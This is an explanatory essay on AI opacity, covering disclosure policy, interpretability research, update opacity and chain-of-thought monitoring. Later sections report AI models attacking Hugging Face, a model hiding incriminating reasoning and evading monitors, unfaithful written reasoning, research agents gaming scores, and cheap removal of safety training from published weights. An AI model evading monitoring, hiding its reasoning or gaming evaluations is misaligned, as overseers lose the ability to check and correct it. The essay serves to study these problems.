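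In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a more powerful system, IsoDDE, and published *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), a 27-page report on how well it performs. The company released neither the model nor a description that would let anyone rebuild it. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who is building open versions of AlphaFold, calls IsoDDE a major advance but says that "we know nothing of the details". The company's president said it had no plans to reveal how the system works.

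According to the report, IsoDDE beats Boltz-2, an open model from 2025, at predicting how strongly a drug will stick to a protein. It also does well on molecules very unlike those in its training data, which AlQuraishi found especially impressive. But outsiders can't tell why. One scientist at a drug company pointed out that Isomorphic had been trying to obtain private data from other firms, so nobody knows how much extra data contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped create Boltz, doubts that such data were essential, because his team is still making progress with public data. If Corso is right, Isomorphic has found a better method, and structural biologists might learn something about proteins by studying it; otherwise, they might learn only that more examples help. The company could settle the question by saying what data it used.

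### What published weights add

Published weights mostly help researchers who study how networks work. Because OpenAI and Meta had published the weights, outsiders could work out how GPT-2 completes sentences about Mary and John, and how Llama adds numbers by representing them on circles. Companies can study their own secret models, as Anthropic did with Claude, but other researchers have to take many of the results on trust.

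Access also makes mistakes easier to correct. The dispute over clocks and pizzas progressed because Zhong's group had published its networks, and the researchers who questioned sparse autoencoders also worked on open models.

A network's final weights don't show how training produced it. To help researchers study that process, the research group EleutherAI released a set of 16 language models called Pythia in 2023, along with 154 snapshots of each model from different stages of training. All the models learned from public data in a known order. In one experiment, the researchers went back to a late snapshot, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining data, and finished the training again. The resulting models showed less gender bias on a standard test. Because only the pronouns had changed, the researchers could be confident that this caused the reduction, which they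 couldn't have been with the final weights alone.

This is the sort of disclosure Price and Rai want, but it has to be unusually complete. Few companies publish snapshots, and many models that biologists and doctors use have no public weights.

### A complete map of a worm

Even complete access doesn't guarantee understanding. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* usually has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a nearly complete map of how these neurons connect, drawn by tracing them through thousands of electron-microscope images. Forty years later, biologists can explain quite a lot of the worm's behaviour, such as how it backs away from a touch on the nose, but nobody can use the map alone to predict what a worm will do next.

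One reason is that the map shows which neurons touch, but not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or quiets the next neuron. Neurons also signal through chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch, and the map doesn't show these signals. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and watched how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from what you would expect from the map, partly because of these chemicals.

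A researcher with a neural network's weights has no such gaps, because she knows the strength of every connection and the exact rule each unit follows. A better comparison is with a computer chip. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether the methods of neuroscience could explain the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early video games. It has about 3,500 transistors, tiny switches that turn currents on and off. They used a simulation of the chip that let them record every transistor at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain.

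Jonas and Kording treated three games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as the chip's behaviours. They switched off each transistor in turn, just as neuroscientists often study a brain region by seeing what an animal can no longer do when that region is damaged. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not the others. No transistor is specialised for a game, though, so it would be a mistake to call one of these a *Donkey Kong* transistor. It might help to add two numbers in a way that only *Donkey Kong* happens to need. The other methods they tried also found patterns without revealing how the chip processes information.

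Engineers understand this chip because they know that its transistors form larger parts, such as adders and the registers that store numbers. Jonas and Kording had all the data but deliberately used methods that didn't supply these concepts. Researchers who switch off parts of a neural network can do the same by mistake, and they have no engineer's plan to check their answer against. So the stronger interpretability studies also test whether an explanation predicts what a changed network will do.

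The case for access is still good. In 2024 scientists published a map of the about 139,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned it into a simple computer model, adding estimates of which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them. The model predicted which neurons would respond to the taste of sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the predictions. The researchers still needed experiments, but they could use the map to choose which ones to do.

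### Public data, patents, regulators and insurers

Price and Rai expected companies to resist a law forcing every company to publish its models, so they looked instead for existing policies that could also encourage disclosure.

One was public funding for data. They mention All of Us, an NIH programme that aims to collect health records and genomes from at least a million Americans. By 2025 it had released data on more than 600,000 people, but its budget that year was about 70% lower than in 2023. Public data have already proved useful in the case of knees. The beer study could serve as a warning about the pain study because the Osteoarthritis Initiative lets other researchers use its X-rays. This would have been much harder if the pain study had relied on a private collection.

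Another proposed policy used patents to reduce secrecy. A patent is supposed to tell other experts how to make the invention, and inventors who use a biological material that they can't describe in words may have to deposit a sample. Price and Rai suggested that companies seeking patents on complex machine-learning models should likewise have to deposit the training data and the trained model. The US Patent Office doesn't appear to have adopted this. Its guidance on AI has mostly concerned who counts as an inventor and what can receive a patent. Price and Rai also recognised that deposits would go out of date, because companies apply for patents early and then keep changing their models. Requiring companies to update their deposits would need an act of Congress, which Price and Rai thought was probably a "dead letter".

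Price and Rai were most hopeful about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software in the United States when doctors can't independently check the basis for its advice. They noted that the agency had not yet asked companies for actual training data or model code. It was then piloting a scheme called Pre-Cert, which would let trusted companies bring software to market faster in return for continuous monitoring. Price and Rai wanted the FDA to also require these companies to publish their training data after a certain period. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new legal powers to run such a scheme.

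The health department's technology office went further. From January 2025, it required suppliers of certified record systems, including Epic, to give hospitals 31 pieces of information about the predictive models they supply, such as what data the developers used and how they tested the model. Hospitals did not get the data itself. In December 2025, the office proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation.

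Finally, insurers could refuse to pay for a model unless its developer disclosed how it was made. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would be the obvious one to go first, because private insurers often follow it. It pays for several AI tools, including one that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, but it has no general rule that developers must publish their training data to be paid.

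None of the four policies has yet produced the disclosure Price and Rai hoped for, though public data have come closest. Tschider (2021) argued in *Legal Opacity*, a published response to their essay, that the right amount of disclosure depends on the sector and on what a technology is for. Consistent with this, regulators have since asked for more information where a model could harm patients, but a description that helps a hospital buy software safely may be of little use to a pharmacologist testing a hypothesis.

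### How much do companies disclose now?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that make large, general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the average of 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were particularly secretive about their training data and the computing power they used. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, so outsiders can't tell whether a good test score reflects ability or memorization.

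Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that this edition was the first to update the questions, and the researchers made several of them stricter. They also scored some secretive companies for the first time. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs said how much computing power it had used to train its model, and in 2025 it didn't, although its overall score was among the highest.

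Publishing weights doesn't make a company transparent in other ways. Wan and colleagues gave three of the most influential developers of open models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, an average transparency score of only 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. But it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so complete disclosure is possible. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that most notable models released in 2025 came without their training code, and that the most common form of release was an online service.

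The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. In the European Commission's template, companies list the main public datasets they used and the top 10% of the internet domains they copied, ranked by amount of content. They can give the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from a billion tokens to ten trillion.

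One of the main purposes of such a summary is to help rights holders, such as newspapers, find out whether a company has copied their work. A scientist would learn much less from it. She could see that a model had probably been trained on a certain medical website, but she would need the individual records to check whether income explains a correlation. The rule also covers only general-purpose models. A specialised model that recommends drug doses would usually fall under other parts of the Act, which give regulators, but not the public, access to documents.

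### What openness costs

Health data can identify people even without their names. Suppose that 10,000 people live in a postal district, half of them women, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so roughly 84% of the residents would share theirs with no one else in the district. Anyone who knew one of these residents' birth date and sex could find their medical record. This is why American rules on sharing health data require hospitals either to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including full birth dates and small geographical areas, or to get an expert to certify that the risk is very small.

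Removing such details can also remove information an expert needs. To find out whether a network is recognising the clinic instead of the knee, she has to know which clinic took each X-ray and when. Privacy rules also differ between countries. Price and Rai worry that strict European rules could make European data harder to disclose, and that researchers would then learn more about American patients than about others.

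Companies may also invest less if they have to share what they produce. Williams's study can't rule this out, because it measured what happened after the genes had been sequenced, not whether Celera would have sequenced them without the prospect of selling access. Competition from Celera may even have sped up the public project. In the mouse study, the looser rules didn't reduce the number of new engineered mice, but academics, who have other reasons to do research, made most of them. Isomorphic Labs has agreements with drug companies that may be worth billions, and it might never have built IsoDDE if it had expected to give the system away.

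Gaming is a problem when people can change what a model measures without changing what it is meant to predict. If a lender published its finding that people who buy felt pads for their furniture tend to repay their loans, unreliable borrowers could buy pads to improve their scores. But if the lender announced that it rewards people for paying their bills on time, borrowers could improve their scores only by doing what the lender wants. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019) argues that people in policy debates often assume gaming justifies secrecy, without asking when the harm outweighs the benefits of disclosure. For most scientific models, the harm from gaming is probably small. A patient has nothing to gain by deceiving software that chooses her dose, and a protein's shape doesn't change in response to a model's prediction.

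Misuse is the most serious objection to publishing weights. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train them further. In 2023 Simon Lermen and his colleagues undid most of this safety training in the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A company can correct or withdraw an online service, but it can't take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

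Biological models raise a similar worry, because one that helps to design medicines might also help to design a pathogen. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. It published the weights, code and data, but to reduce this risk it left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. The model did poorly on those viruses, as intended. Other researchers then recovered part of the missing ability by training the published model on such viruses, so the precaution makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

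These costs depend on what a company discloses. Releasing the weights creates most of the risk of misuse, and releasing patients' records creates most of the risk to privacy. A pharmacologist can check whether the breakfast correlation is real using the records alone. A researcher studying how the model combines its inputs needs the weights, but may not need any real patient's records.

### Letting some experts in

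Companies can disclose information about a model without making it public. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) recommend rules under which companies release information in stages, in part, through an intermediary, or only to certain audiences. They argue that these options leave far fewer good reasons for secrecy than people usually suppose. They would also make more disclosure the default when a model's errors fall much more heavily on some social groups than on others, unless the developer could show why not.

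Price and Rai mention a working example, Yale University's YODA Project, which reviews scientists' proposals for scientific merit before giving them access to data from drug companies' clinical trials. The scientists may not use the data commercially or in lawsuits. DeepMind's arrangement for the AlphaFold 3 weights is similar, except that DeepMind itself decides who gets them.

Experts can even analyse data without taking a copy. In 2020 researchers in England set up OpenSAFELY, which keeps patients' records where they already are. Scientists write a program, test it on invented data and send it to run on the real records. They get back only summary results, and anyone can see the programs they ran. The first major study covered 17 million adults and looked for factors linked to death from COVID-19.

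One of its results was that current smokers seemed about 11% less likely to die than people who had never smoked, after the researchers adjusted for other illnesses and for poverty. When they adjusted only for age and sex, smokers were more likely to die. They added the other factors one at a time and found that much of the reversal came from adjusting for chronic lung disease. Smoking causes lung disease, so adjusting for it hides part of smoking's harm. They could work this out because they had the individual records and could rerun the analysis with different adjustments. If a company had announced only that its model associated smoking with survival, other scientists might have spent months looking for a protective chemical in tobacco.

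Similar access would help people who study models, as it helped the successful teams in Anthropic's experiment with a deliberately faulty model. A company could let outside researchers run such tests on its computers without giving them a copy of the weights.

Someone still has to choose the experts, and a company that does so may turn away its critics or competitors. *Nature*'s reviewers were vetted experts, yet one of them couldn't get AlphaFold 3's code. An independent body such as Yale is better placed to control access, though small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries may still struggle to qualify. Restricted access also brings in fewer newcomers, and in the mouse study, newcomers were the main group to take up the mice once access was opened.

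## Does understanding keep up with new models?

An outside expert who gets permission to study a company's model may not finish before the company replaces it. Her explanation of the old model could be excellent, but doctors would by then be using one she had never examined. Opacity will fall from one generation of models to the next only if researchers learn to explain models faster than developers change them.

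### Using answers before anyone can explain them

People used aspirin for decades before they knew how it worked. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2019) compares this to a loan. We get the benefit of an answer now and tell ourselves we'll find the explanation later. Such a loan can be worth taking, since it would be absurd to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works.

The name comes from technical debt, a programmers' term for the problems that hasty changes to software cause later. A company adds one quick fix on top of another until nobody understands the whole system. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payment software, and millions of customers couldn't withdraw money or pay bills. The trouble lasted for days while the bank looked for the cause.

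Intellectual debt is risky partly because people can't tell when a system that has always been right will be wrong. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with complete confidence.

Zittrain also worries about what happens when unexplained systems interact. In his example, which involves no machine learning, two Amazon booksellers in 2011 were offering the same unremarkable biology book for about $1.7 million and $2.1 million. The first seller always charged 0.9983 times the second's price, to undercut it slightly. The second, who probably didn't own a copy and planned to buy one from the first, always charged 1.27059 times the first's price. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% every time both sellers updated.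 At that rate a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

Anyone who saw the two rules could explain the result. With opaque models, people would have to discover such effects by testing the models in combination. Ten models can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty can form over a million.

Zittrain proposes tracking the debt with a kind of public balance sheet that would list where society relies on answers nobody can explain. Like Price and Rai, he suggests that companies deposit hidden data and algorithms where researchers can study them.

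The comparison between using an unexplained technology and taking out a loan fits drugs better than neural networks. Aspirin was still on sale when Vane explained how it works, but when a company withdraws a neural network, the need to explain it disappears without anyone having learned how it worked, and its replacement needs a new explanation.

### When an update undoes what people have learned

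Developers often have good reasons to change a model. A hospital's patients, equipment and record-keeping change over the years, so a model trained on old data tends to become less accurate, and its developer retrains it on newer data. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters the same symptoms for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. If even experts who inspect the model can't say why the two versions disagree, the model has what Hatherley calls update opacity.

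The doctor can't assume that the newer answer is better, because extra training data sometimes makes a model less accurate. She may also have spent months learning when to trust the old version. In research that Hatherley cites, people and models performed much worse together after an update, until the people had learned the new version's strengths and weaknesses. If two hospitals each retrain the same software on their own patients, a doctor who works at both has to learn two models.

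Human experts and the committees that write medical guidelines also change their minds. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which left many doctors confused and distrustful. But a doctor can ask a colleague why their recommendation changed, and the answer will usually help.

Hatherley is mainly concerned with people who use a model to make decisions, but researchers who study models have a similar problem. Suppose they find the unit in the breakfast model that detects furanocoumarins, and the company then retrains the model. The new version may detect them with a different unit, or with hundreds of units. What the pharmacologist learned about the enzyme is still true, because the patients' bodies haven't changed. So an update can undo progress on tool opacity, but not on system opacity.

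Most explanation methods don't help much with this, because they describe one version of a model at a time. Hatherley would like methods that explain why two versions gave different answers, though he expects them to be approximate, like other such explanations. Developers could also publish notes with each update, but a note about average accuracy won't help a doctor understand why one patient's dose has changed.

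Another option is to make updates less disruptive. Researchers can measure disruption with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For example, suppose the old version of a dosing program is right for 800 patients out of 1,000 and the new version is right for 900. The new version's 100 mistakes might all be among the 200 patients the old one got wrong, which gives a compatibility score of 100%. Or they might all be among the 800 it got right, which gives 700/800, or 87.5%. In the second case, the program makes new mistakes on patients for whom doctors had learned to trust it. An update with a high score preserves what users have learned about when to rely on the model, but it doesn't help anyone understand why the model gives its answers.

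### How a share can fall while knowledge grows

Even if updates never undid any of their understanding, researchers could fall behind. Suppose they can explain 10 of the 100 things that today's models do. Each year after that, the number they can explain grows by half, while the newest models do twice as many things as the previous year's.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
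|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things the newest models do | 100 | 200 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Things researchers can explain | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 76 |
| Share explained | 10% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 2.4% |

After five years, researchers know more than seven times as much as they did at the start, but they can explain a much smaller share of what models do. If the five explanations added in the first year all cover things the original models already did, the share of those models' behavior that researchers can explain rises from 10% to 15%. The original models have then become less opaque, even though opacity has risen across generations.

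The table is based on the assumption that every explanation still holds for later models. If a third of the 15 explanations fail for the new models after one year, the share is 5% instead of 7.5%. If researchers instead tripled what they could explain each year, the share would rise to 15% after one year, even if models seemed to be changing fast.

These numbers are invented, because nobody knows how to count the things a model does. The closest real figures, such as Anthropic's estimate that its diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, come from different methods applied to different models, so they don't form a trend. Measuring the share of a model's behaviors that we can explain also treats them all as equally important, though most people would rather know how a model decides whether to refuse a dangerous request than how it chooses a rhyme.

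### Seven weeks at the top

We can at least compare how often new models appear with how long researchers take to describe them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines more than 50 tests into one index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then through June 2026 the lead changed 17 times. The median time at the top was about seven weeks.

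Some of these changes were large steps to a different kind of model. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Models that don't do this have improved by about 6 points a year.

Still, seven weeks is only the time a model typically leads, and people may use it for much longer. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, including some within the margin of error. A new leader also may not be a new network. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and the two may have much in common.

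For the time it takes to describe a model's internals, some of the best-known interpretability studies give a rough idea:

| Model | Released | What researchers described | Published | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | February 2019 | How it completes sentences about Mary and John | November 2022 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A list of 16 million features | June 2024 | 15 |
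| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | Lists of up to 34 million features | May 2024 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | How features combine in some of its answers | March 2025 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | How it tracks the length of a line | October 2025 | 11 |

The median delay is 11 months, long enough for about seven models to lead the index in turn. When OpenAI published its list of features for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus had been ahead of GPT-4 for three months. Each of these studies also described only part of a model.

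Five famous studies are a poor sample, and publication dates can mislead. Companies can examine a model before they release it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's researchers checked Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release for internal signs that it was recognising tests. The delay may be much longer for outsiders, because they can't study the inside of most leading models.

### Reading what a model writes

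Language models that write out their reasoning give people another way to see what they are doing. A person or another program can check this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble. When several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. A year earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had recommended monitoring chains of thought but warned that this might be fragile, since developers' choices could weaken it.

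Written reasoning has never been a complete record of how a model reaches its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that this test is too strict, because a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test counted as faithful on other measures.

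The evidence from 2026 suggests that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what appeared in their reasoning. This was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily keep something out of it.

Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls this "a substantial decrease" in monitorability (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers had told the model to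 evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, so the newer model seems to behave better, but that is harder to check. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models other than reading their reasoning.

Part of the concern about Astra was that OpenAI built some of the model as a looped transformer, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*. An ordinary transformer passes its calculations through each layer once per token, and reasons at length by writing text and reading it back. A looped transformer sends its calculations through the same group of layers several times before it writes anything, so some of its reasoning never appears in words. Companies like this design because it can match an ordinary transformer's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist,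 Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn consulted were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

In November Pachocki and his colleagues published OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study of what causes the trend. They found that models that predict text better before any further training can also solve more problems without writing down the steps, and that some design changes have the same effect. Rewarding models for good results, or training them on text that other models wrote, can give them more control over their written reasoning. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. According to Inc. Russia,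 the study also found that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

Inc. Russia also mentions an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model reasoning at length can sometimes match a larger model reasoning briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. To some extent, then, companies can choose how opaque their models are, and the more opaque choice is often cheaper.

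The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, sees the same trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. This is the most direct evidence we have on how opacity changes between generations, and it suggests that opacity is increasing. But it is about how easily people can catch certain kinds of behaviour, which they can sometimes do without understanding the model. Researchers could be learning more about what happens inside networks even as the models' written reasoning becomes less informative.

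### Do researchers have to start again each time?

The comparison of seven weeks with eleven months is too pessimistic if methods carry over from one model to the next. The wait was so long for GPT-2 mainly because researchers had to develop the methods first. Once sparse autoencoders worked on large models, Anthropic's team could publish a list of features for Claude 3 Sonnet within months of its release. Some findings carry over too, such as the circles that tiny networks and Llama both use for addition.

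Researchers who already understand one version of a model can also study only what has changed in the next. In 2024 Jack Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic proposed crosscoders, which build a single list of features for two models and show which features they share and which belong to only one. This is close to what Hatherley asks for. But Julian Minder and his colleagues found in 2025 that crosscoders can make a feature look new when both models have it, so the method isn't fully reliable yet.

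AI systems might also do much of the research, and they can work far faster than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this on ten common faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each fault, five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again.

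The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method outscored the best human one on all seven faults that people worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

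In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the agent had raised the model's score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If a model can do useful research on its successor in 60 hours, such research could easily fit into seven weeks.

However, the agents in this research were scored on how well they changed a model's behavior, regardless of why their methods worked. After an agent had made a model less sycophantic, researchers had a better model but knew no more about what had changed inside it, which added to what Zittrain calls intellectual debt.

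Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing the method, its purpose and the data, and another program checked that the paper matched the code. This disclosure makes the way a model was trained less opaque. But the agents wrote 1,601 of these papers, and a person who spent 15 minutes on each would need about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read them all. The methods also tended to become more complex as a run went on.

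The same approach would be harder to use for explanations, because it requires results that can be scored. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended research, where people can't easily tell good work from bad. Researchers could score an explanation by how well it predicts the behaviour of an altered network, if they hid most of these tests from the agent. They would also need to guard against cheating, which Chen's group caught in 2.4% of attempts. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

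### Explanations that only an AI can follow

Automated research could also produce explanations that score very well but no person can follow. Zittrain expects people to build things "that can only be predicted, while never understood, by other AI". He thinks we would then depend on AI to tell us what to do, and lose the warning we get when a theory we understand stops working.

Such an explanation, like the million-page one of the breakfast model, wouldn't by itself make a model less opaque to people, but it might help indirectly, because the AI could answer questions. A pharmacologist might not want the full explanation of the breakfast model, only to know why one patient's dose rose after the latest update. A doctor can ask a colleague that kind of question, but not an ordinary dosing program.

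To find out whether the answers help, researchers could ask her to predict the model's doses for 20 new patients, once before reading the answers and once after. The model has become less opaque to her if she goes from 9 correct predictions to 16, but not if she stays at 9, however accurate the AI's explanation is.

She would also have to trust the AI, and an AI that reads another model's reasoning can make strange mistakes. In a simulation that Exame describes, AISI used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a record of the older model's actions, and 51% when it could also read the older model's full chain of thought. OpenAI hasn't explained why or said how many records the test included. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped. AISI points out that models from the same family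 may share blind spots. If they do, using one to explain another could hide the problems people are looking for.
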